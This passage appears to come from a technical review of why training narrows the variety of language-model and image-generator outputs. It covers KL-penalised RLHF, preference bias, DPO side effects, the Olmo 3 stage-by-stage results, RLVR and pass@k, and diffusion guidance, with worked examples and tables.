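Two correct answers have the same reward, but the more common one has a larger $\pi_i$, so its score rises faster. Suppose one correct answer starts at 30%, another at 20%, and a wrong one at 50%. By the time 99% of the answers are correct, the split between the two correct ones has gone from 60:40 to about 83:17.

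Dymetman adds a reason that applies even with a KL penalty. A real language model can't reduce the probability of every wrong answer to zero, so it can't match the ideal target, and it matters which imperfect model the objective prefers. His example has five possible answers, three of them correct. The first model below nearly preserves the base model's proportions among the correct answers, and the second has mostly abandoned two of them:

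| | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Correct answer 3 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
| First candidate | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 93% |
| Second candidate | 5% | 5% | 88% | 98% |

When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the objective favors the second candidate because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh the penalty. As $\beta$ falls further, the pressure to settle on a few safe answers grows. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which Dymetman co-wrote, likewise describes reverse KL as increasingly mode-seeking as $\beta$ shrinks, even if the target is diverse. The textbook account is relevant again here because the model can't match the target, as that account requires. How much this matters in practice depends on how flexible large language models are, which neither paper measures.

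The same limitation can bring back unequal rewards. A model may be able to choose a solution method but not guarantee that it will carry it out correctly, so the effective reward for a method is its success rate. If one method works 95% of the time and another 90%, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the optimum multiplies the odds of the more reliable one by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this for strategies, meaning groups of answers that training strengthens or weakens together. If the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to $\beta$, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy despite a fixed KL or JS penalty. In their experiments on two model families, accuracy eventually fell abruptly under all five standard training recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one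 with a JS penalty. They attribute the fall to the loss of alternative strategies. If they are right, collapse reduces accuracy as well as variety.

### What the rewards favour

For open requests, the reward usually comes from people's preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these preferences contain a typicality bias, meaning that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. The idea has roots in psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to process. The paper writes the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

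$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. An exponent of 2 turns a 60:40 split between two answers into 69:31, and an exponent of 7 turns it into 94:6. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/2 or 1/7 would have the same effect, but here the sharpening is a permanent part of the model.

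To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a response one standard deviation less typical. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the four, so this isn't purely a human bias.

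The bias seems real, but its size is uncertain. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ (0.57 and 0.65 with two base models) are also based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a per-token estimate of 0.6 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only 0.006 in the formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would then be 1.06 instead of 7, and a 60:40 split would hardly change. The exponent would be 7 again only if $\beta$ were about 0.001.

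Variety can disappear even if raters have no such bias, because a single reward has to stand for people who disagree. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer the river and 40% prefer the thief. The rewards that fit these votes differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the river $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as often as the thief, or in 98% of answers. The model's answers would match the 60:40 split only at $\beta = 1$.

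*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more votes wouldn't help with typicality bias or disagreement among raters, because the reward already describes the average rater correctly. It also reports that collapse isn't guaranteed, since some combinations of model and dataset produce answers more varied than the target distribution.

### Side effects of DPO

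In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. For a prompt with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the probability of the chosen response falls from 30% to 20% and that of the rejected one falls from 20% to 1%, the loss still improves, because the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 20. But the 29 percentage points they lost have gone to responses that no rater compared.

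*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This can be harmless if the probability moves to responses with a similar meaning, but in some cases it moves to responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

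Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of rejected tokens shifts probability towards tokens the model already favoured, as Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) summarise in *ECHO*. That would reduce variety by making an existing favourite even more dominant, without any rater having asked for it.

*ECHO* reports a far more extreme outcome. The team trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, to rank lists of four responses about driving situations. On 600 new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it had to write an answer, it nearly always degenerated into repeating "textt", a meaningless token that had received 89% of the displaced probability. With the same kind of training, 14 of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

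Li and colleagues trace this collapse to a shift in the model's last internal representation that is nearly the same for every position and response. The shift lowers the scores of chosen and rejected responses together, so it barely changes a loss that only compares them. It can then keep growing until one token scores higher than all others. When the team added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, that copy also collapsed, while random shifts of the same size did not cause a collapse.

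Ordinary DPO did not cause collapse, even with three times the usual amount of training, because it pushes responses apart less. The loss that did cause collapse keeps widening the gap between responses until their average log-probability per token differs by about 42. DPO adds up the log-probabilities over the whole response, so a difference of about 0.3 per token is enough. SimPO, a DPO variant that averages over tokens and has no reference model, falls between them, at 2.4. It caused collapse only when the team updated all the model's parameters and trained for three times as long.

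This kind of collapse does not explain well why assistants write about rivers, because the base model almost never used the token "Textt" but already wrote about rivers often. The squeezing effect is a more plausible contributor to the sameness of everyday outputs.

### Sharpening at the moment of sampling

Sampling settings act on the distribution that training produces. Suppose the choice between the river and the thief depends on a single word, and the river has a 92% share after training at $\beta = 0.1$. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from about 11 to about 123, which raises the river's share to 99%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the thief, because the river's share alone exceeds the cut-off. The same setting would have left the original 60:40 split unchanged. Image generators have a similar control, called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces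 variety.

The effect of cut-offs compounds over a longer text. If top-p removes 10% of the probability at each of 20 steps, only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the texts the model would otherwise have written remain possible. In practice the loss is often smaller, because at many steps one token has nearly all the probability and top-p removes less than 10%. Much of the lost text is also incoherent text that top-p is meant to remove.

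Raising the temperature can undo only some of the sharpening. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), assistants had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the raw scores differed by more than 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

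Temperature also can't change which answer is the most likely. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) compared a small assistant model's answers to US opinion surveys with people's answers. Using the human results to choose the best temperature for each question reduced the average distance between the two distributions from 0.22 to 0.11. No temperature could produce a match when the model ranked the options in a different order than people did.

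## At which training stage is variety lost, and is the loss only of bad answers?

In the most detailed study, the largest drop in variety came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the model still only imitates examples. The theory of mode-seeking training suggests that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, which come later, should cause most of the loss. Part of the lost variety was wrong or off-topic answers, and the size of that part depends heavily on the task.

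### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model and twelve models trained from it. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

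Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and school mathematics to stories and contested questions. The team discarded the reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table gives the average change in mean cosine distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
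| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

These figures don't show which methods narrow a model more. DPO lowered Think's variety by only 4 points, but only 38 points remained before DPO. It therefore removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in Think, compared with more than a third in Instruct.

The figure for Instruct's SFT reflects two rounds of SFT, because Instruct started from Think after Think's own SFT rather than from the base model. The first round left 38% of the base model's variety, and the second, on different examples, brought it back up to 62%, so the same method both removed variety and restored some of it.

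Karouzos and colleagues believe the training examples explain the difference. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including three GPT models. The explanation is plausible, because a model trained to imitate two similar teachers should produce a narrow range of answers. But the two lines also differ in their starting points and in the kinds of task they were trained on, and nobody has yet run a comparison that varies only the number of teachers. Instruct's broader data also didn't prevent the loss, since both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety.

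RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because training had barely changed most of these models, and a barely changed model will naturally keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and Think 93%. A language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for both Think and Instruct. Reinforcement learning considerably narrowed Instruct's answers on GSM8K, removing 37% of the base model's variety and more than undoing a 21% gain from DPO.

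### Why studies blame different stages

Researchers first suspected RLHF, as in the early discussion of text-davinci-002. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. Karouzos and colleagues cite other work that attributes repetitive stories to DPO, sameness in creative tasks to the reward stage, and sameness in reasoning to SFT.

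These findings may all be correct for the models and tasks studied. Even within the Instruct line, how much variety each stage removes depends on the task. For one-sentence news summaries, SFT removed 37% of the base model's variety and DPO another 44%. For stories, the losses were 49% and 9%.

Parikh used the one-word census to test several open models at each stage. Each model answered the 96 prompts 20 times, and the score was again surprisal, which is low when a model gives the same answers as the 105 models in the census:

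| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In all three, SFT shifted answers towards the common ones far more than any other training stage did. The models also repeated themselves more. The entropy of the 32B model's answers corresponds to roughly nine equally common answers per category before SFT, two and a half after it, and just over two at the end of training.

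The drop in surprisal after SFT is partly an artefact, though. A base model treats "Name a tree" as text to continue and may not name a tree at all, so some of the drop comes from learning to answer. Parikh's comparison of the probabilities that models give to each category's popular answers avoids this problem. SFT didn't change how often the 32B model ranked the census favourite first, but it raised the favourite's share of the probability among these answers from 44% to 58%. SFT seems to have strengthened an existing preference, but by much less than the drop in surprisal suggests.

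Later stages can also make a favourite answer less common. The share of "serendipity" among the 32B model's answers to "Pick a word" jumped to 14% with SFT, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning can widen or narrow a model

SFT rewards a model for matching its examples, so nothing in its objective favors answers that are less varied than the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. $C$ equals 1 divided by the order-2 effective number of answers. The paper divides the model's $C$ by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed, or more varied than the people.

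A small set of examples can make a model repetitive by chance alone. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so $C$ is 0.5. A model that perfectly fits two randomly chosen examples will see the same answer twice in half of all cases, and will then always give that answer. Averaged over all cases, its collision probability is 0.75. With $n$ examples, the average is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2n}$, which is only 0.505 for a hundred. Other errors can push the other way. A model that starts with a nearly flat distribution, for instance, may remain over-dispersed until it has seen enough data. The paper also proves a limit on the mismatch between a target $p$ and a model $q$:

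$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model with a forward KL of 0.01 can therefore differ from its target by at most 0.1 in collision probability. As SFT brings a model closer to its target, its variety has to approach the target's too.

The team then fine-tuned four small assistant models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as people from the same demographic group to give matching answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but fine-tuning on a small set of answers raised its ratio to 2.22 on one US survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, each model's median ratio stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey.

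In programming, the two Qwen models were over-dispersed, meaning their programs varied more in structure than people's accepted solutions, while the two Gemma models' programs varied less. The ratios between model and human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to 1.

These results fit the idea that the training examples matter more than the training method. Think imitated two models and became narrow, whereas these models imitated many people and varied about as much as people do. However, the tests are limited because survey answers come from a short list of options, and a model can match the spread of people's opinions while favouring the wrong ones. It is unclear whether the same method would work for long, open-ended answers, partly because few datasets contain thousands of human replies to comparable requests.

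Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that ordinary SFT on developers' usual instruction data narrowed models' outputs. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. More examples would help with the neglected patterns, but not with variety that was never in the examples.

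### Does visible reasoning cause the sameness?

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might steer every answer towards the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started Think's replies with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but the variety of its answers barely changed (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without). The result was similar on contested questions (0.091 with reasoning and 0.102 without). The team concludes that the sameness is in the trained model itself.

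Their detailed results contradict this for summaries. Removing Think's reasoning doubled the cosine distance between its summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its summaries of news articles also became much more varied. But both kinds of summary got worse. The share of Reddit summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, and for one set of news articles it fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of failed summaries.

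### Lost errors and lost alternatives

If a model stops making mistakes, its answers become more alike, and nobody would complain. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of alternatives on tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured variety twice, once over all 16 outputs ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones only ($D_c$). The share of the drop that remains among correct outputs is then

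$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

For the finished Instruct model, their results work out as follows. IFEval consists of instructions with checkable rules, such as a word limit, while MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems:

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
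| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, which don't match these results. For MBPP, 38% is exactly the part of the drop that does not remain, so the two parts may be swapped in the text. Either way, nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers, while on HumanEval nearly all of it was among programs that didn't work.

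The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of these problems in 16 attempts, and measuring variety among correct programs requires at least two per problem. The base model's score therefore comes from a few problems, probably the easiest ones. The task still shows that a model's correct outputs can vary much less than its outputs overall. One RL-Zero model with longer training on code got 66% of its programs right and had slightly more varied outputs overall than the base model (0.439), but variety among its correct programs was only 0.071.

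Variety among correct answers is useful when people combine several attempts. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model were each right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Quality-adjusted diversity measures how much variety a user finds among the good outputs. Suppose a base model gives 16 answers, of which four are good and all four differ, while an assistant gives 16 good answers that contain six different ideas. A larger share of the base model's good answers are distinct, but the assistant's user gets more good ideas. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models had more variety among high-quality outputs than other models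 did. That result is compatible with the losses in the table, because a model's good outputs can repeat each other more often and still include more distinct answers in total.

No program can sort good answers from bad on open-ended tasks, but quality ratings offer some evidence. After SFT, the judge preferred Instruct's summaries of one set of news articles to the references only 20% of the time. DPO raised this to 95%, while the distance between summaries fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Most of what DPO removed there may have been bad summaries. For stories, the judge nearly always preferred the finished models' output, but it varied only about 37% as much as the base model's. Nobody measured how varied the base model's good stories were, so it isn't known how much of this loss would bother a reader.

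### The trouble with base models as a baseline

A base model asked for a summary may continue with another forum post, a list of links or a summary of something else. Embedding-based scores count all of this as variety. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that base models often give "unformatted or non-sensical responses" unless the prompt includes worked examples. The Olmo 3 base model solved under 2% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and most of the variety in its answers was among wrong ones.

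A loss of 62% of the base model's variety doesn't mean that users lost 62% of the useful ideas, because a base model's variety can include off-task text. The Olmo study's sampling temperature, however, makes the loss look smaller. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0, at which its answers would have been about 14% more varied. This effect is small compared with that of the off-task text a base model can produce. Comparing only correct answers, or using people's answers as the baseline, avoids most of the problem.

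### Do models lose problems they could once solve?

In mathematics and programming, researchers usually ask whether a model can still find a correct answer if it gets many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model can improve on a single attempt and still lose ground on many, as in this invented case with two problems:

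| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, and ran similar tests on code and on mathematics with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

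Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap. A mild KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The loss is therefore not just a general sharpening of probabilities.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training may settle on a wrong approach before the model ever produces the rare correct one. During training, the model usually makes only a handful of attempts per problem and learns from the ones that succeed. If it solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail. The paper predicts that losses will be concentrated on such borderline problems, since a model can't lose the ability to solve problems it could never solve.

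Other researchers dispute that RLVR only narrows the range of solutions a model finds. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which trained models occasionally found correct solutions that their base models had not. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes the argument that this narrowing occurs only in subjects where the base model was already well trained. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training kept the trained model ahead of its base model.

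*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that both sides are partly right. It tracked individual problems through training, including those the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved, so the total fell despite the gains. When only the hardest group of training problems was used to update the model, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Chance affects these counts, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

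The comparison also depends on the length limit for answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models produce longer, more rambling answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them. This lowers the base model's whole curve, which can create a crossover by putting the base model behind at one attempt, or hide one by keeping it behind at many attempts. The paper recommends testing the difference between the two models on the same problems, because separate error bars can't establish that the curves cross.

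The evidence suggests that standard RLVR can make a model lose rare correct solutions, but this isn't a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach. The loss also matters only to someone who can make many attempts at each problem. Even with 16 attempts at geometry problems, the Olmo 3 base model solved 50%, fewer than Think (60%) and Instruct (63%).

Less varied answers don't necessarily mean fewer solvable problems. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Think lost 62% of its variety in the step where it learned to imitate solutions of this kind.

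## Do image generators narrow in the same way?

Image generators show much the same pattern as text models. Newer ones follow prompts more closely than older ones but produce more similar images for the same prompt, and collections of real photos vary more than collections of generated images. Some of the narrowing happens while the model generates an image, so it can produce near-duplicates even if training preserved the variety of its data.

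### How guidance sharpens a prompt

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that its developers add to training images. To make a picture, it starts from random noise and, at each of several dozen steps, predicts the noise and removes a little of it. The prompt influences every prediction. The starting noise is different each time, so one prompt can lead to many pictures.

Without further help, the pictures often match the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, the usual remedy, makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

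$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished image. A weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger weight pushes the prediction further away from the one without a prompt. Ideally, this would change the distribution of finished images to

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

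Suppose the prompt "a boat on a lake" gives 70% sailing boats and 30% rowing boats, while the model without a prompt draws the two equally often. With $w = 3$, sailing boats get a weight of $0.5 \times 1.4^3 = 1.372$ and rowing boats $0.5 \times 0.6^3 = 0.108$, or about 93% and 7% after normalizing. With $w = 7.5$, a common default, 99.8% would be sailing boats. Real samplers only approximate these shares because they apply the formula to noisy, half-finished images, which isn't exactly equivalent to sharpening the distribution of finished images.

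Unlike a low temperature, guidance amplifies whatever the prompt makes more common than usual, which may not be what is most common overall. If the model also drew 70% sailing boats without a prompt, both ratios would be 1 and the shares would stay at 70% and 30% at any guidance weight.

### Following the prompt or varying the picture

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. They generated ten images for each of 5,000 photo captions with different versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, and varied the guidance weight. A second model answered questions about whether each image showed what the caption described. More guidance usually improved the match with the caption and reduced the variety among the ten images. Most of the improvement in matching came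 between weights of about 1 and 3. Above 7.5, the images mostly stopped becoming more realistic.

The same trade-off appeared between generations of models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 could produce the most varied images, while images from the later SDXL matched their captions best. When the prompts named everyday objects in six regions of the world, the newer models produced less varied images than the older ones in every region.

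Those models are now old, but a recent test shows a similar pattern. For Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, 58 people looked at sets of four images and wrote down what they wanted to vary, such as the dog's breed or the camera angle. The team scored the sets with the Vendi Score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Converted back to effective numbers of images, their results are:

| Model | Variety in the requested aspect (out of 4) | Overall variety (out of 4) | Match with the prompt |
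|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.63 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.61 | 2.03 | 0.83 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 1.43 | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.89 |

Of the four models, the two that follow prompts best are also the least varied, though four models are too few to establish a rule. The first column probably overstates how similar the outputs are, because people ask for variation in whatever looks too similar, but the overall scores rank the models in nearly the same order.

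Guidance explains only part of this. When Khanuja and colleagues varied the guidance weight of Qwen-Image, the overall score rose by at most 0.13, or about 0.4 of an image out of four. Giving the same model four differently worded prompts raised it by up to 0.39. The model can evidently produce more varied images than it does when only the starting noise changes.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, offer an explanation for why the starting noise matters so little in recent models. They found that the model's internal features, averaged over the whole picture, become almost the same early in the generation process, whatever noise the model started from. This limits how much the later steps can change the image. Weakening the average during the early steps made the images more varied, which suggests that the average helps cause the sameness.

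### Round cookies

A prompt leaves most details of a picture open, and models tend to fill them in the same way each time. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) studied these defaults for 100 everyday concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote six prompts, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", and about four questions, such as what shape the cookie is. Each of 12 image models generated 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o answered the questions for every picture, and its answers matched the majority of human annotators in 90.2% of 1,000 test cases.

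The score for each question is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. If $m$ answers are possible and $p_v$ is the share of answer $v$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v}{\log_2 m}$$

If 80% of the suitcases look vintage and 20% modern, the score is 0.72. At 98% and 2%, it is 0.14. These are the average scores for half of the models:

| Model | All six prompts together | Each prompt separately |
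|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 |

For 39% to 56% of the questions, depending on the model, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, even with all six prompts combined. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round.

A score of 1 would require equal numbers of cookies of every shape, so the training data are a fairer baseline. Rassin and colleagues selected captions that mention an object without describing the attribute being measured from LAION, the web collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. The real images with these captions scored 0.64 to 0.65, and images that three early models generated from the same captions scored 0.62 to 0.68. The shares of each answer in the real and generated images also matched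 fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.88.

These early models therefore produced images roughly as varied as the web images they were trained on. People rarely write "yellow banana", so a model learns that "banana" on its own means a yellow one.

It's unclear whether the same explanation applies to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, which score much lower. Rassin and colleagues did not compare these two models with the data they were trained on, and the newer models differ from the older ones in size, design and data all at once. Across the 12 models, larger ones tended to produce less varied images (a correlation of -0.7). Models that more often left out the requested object also scored higher for variety. The score excludes those failed images, so they can't have inflated it directly.

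### Lighthouses and cathedrals

If models fill in missing details with defaults, repeated copying should make those defaults more common. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* with a loop of two models. SDXL drew a picture, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and SDXL drew the next picture from that description. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, with LLaVA at seven different temperatures. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a picture of a luxurious red room.

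The descriptions changed quickly at first, then changed less after about 20 rounds. Many of the 700 runs ended in similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a loop with other models also settled quickly, with similarities between successive images generally above 0.75 from the second round on. Those similarities compare images within a single run, so they don't show that different runs end in the same place.

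The recurring scenes are easy to see in the published images, but the much-quoted figure of 12 motifs is unreliable. It comes from a clustering method that requires choosing the number of clusters. The team's rule for choosing that number gave between 14 and 20 clusters for each temperature separately, but 12 for all 700 runs together. The full set can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts, so 12 can't be a literal count.

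The loop's results may also depend more on the model that writes the descriptions than on the one that generates the images. When the team combined four image generators with four description models, the choice of description model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. The instruction to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic scenes. Stories and drawings also drift towards familiar forms when people pass them along a chain, and the experiment has no human chain for comparison.

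### Generated images against real ones

Farnia and colleagues compared generated images with real ones on a larger scale, using published samples from models that date from 2018 to 2023. The most varied generator for each collection still had a lower Vendi Score than the real images:

| Collection | Real images | Most varied generator | Share of the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2,534 | 2,280 (ADM) | 90% |
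| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 (DDPM) | 87% |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 (StyleGAN-XL) | 67% |

They also used an order-2 relative of the Vendi Score called RKE, which is 1 divided by the average squared similarity between two random images. Every generator scored lower than the real images on RKE too, by at least 7% on ImageNet and 25% on faces. The real images scored at least as high as the generated ones with all four embedding networks they tried.

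Measures that use the real images as a reference gave more mixed results. Recall, the share of real images inside the region that the generated ones occupy, ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 on ImageNet and never exceeded 0.44 on faces. But coverage, the share of real images with a generated one nearby, reached 0.96 for StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet. The model's Vendi Score was still 13% below that of the real images, which can happen when a model generates some kinds of image too often.

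Farnia and colleagues suggest that part of the gap exists before training begins, because a finite training set is on average less varied than the population it comes from. As with fine-tuning on a few survey answers, some of the variety is missing from the sample by chance. For $r$ possible kinds of item and a large sample of $n$, the shortfall in entropy is about

$$H(P) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\hat{P}_n)\bigr] \approx \frac{r-1}{2n}$$

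where $P$ is the population and $\hat{P}_n$ the sample. With 1,000 equally common kinds of image and 5,000 examples, the shortfall is about 0.1, so the sample has an effective number of about 900 kinds instead of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to the Vendi Score. A generator that matched its training set perfectly would inherit the shortfall.

To see whether the amount of data matters in practice, the team trained the same designs on parts of each collection:

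| Model and training data | Vendi Score | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, all of ImageNet | 2,203 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| StyleGAN-XL, half | 1,432 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
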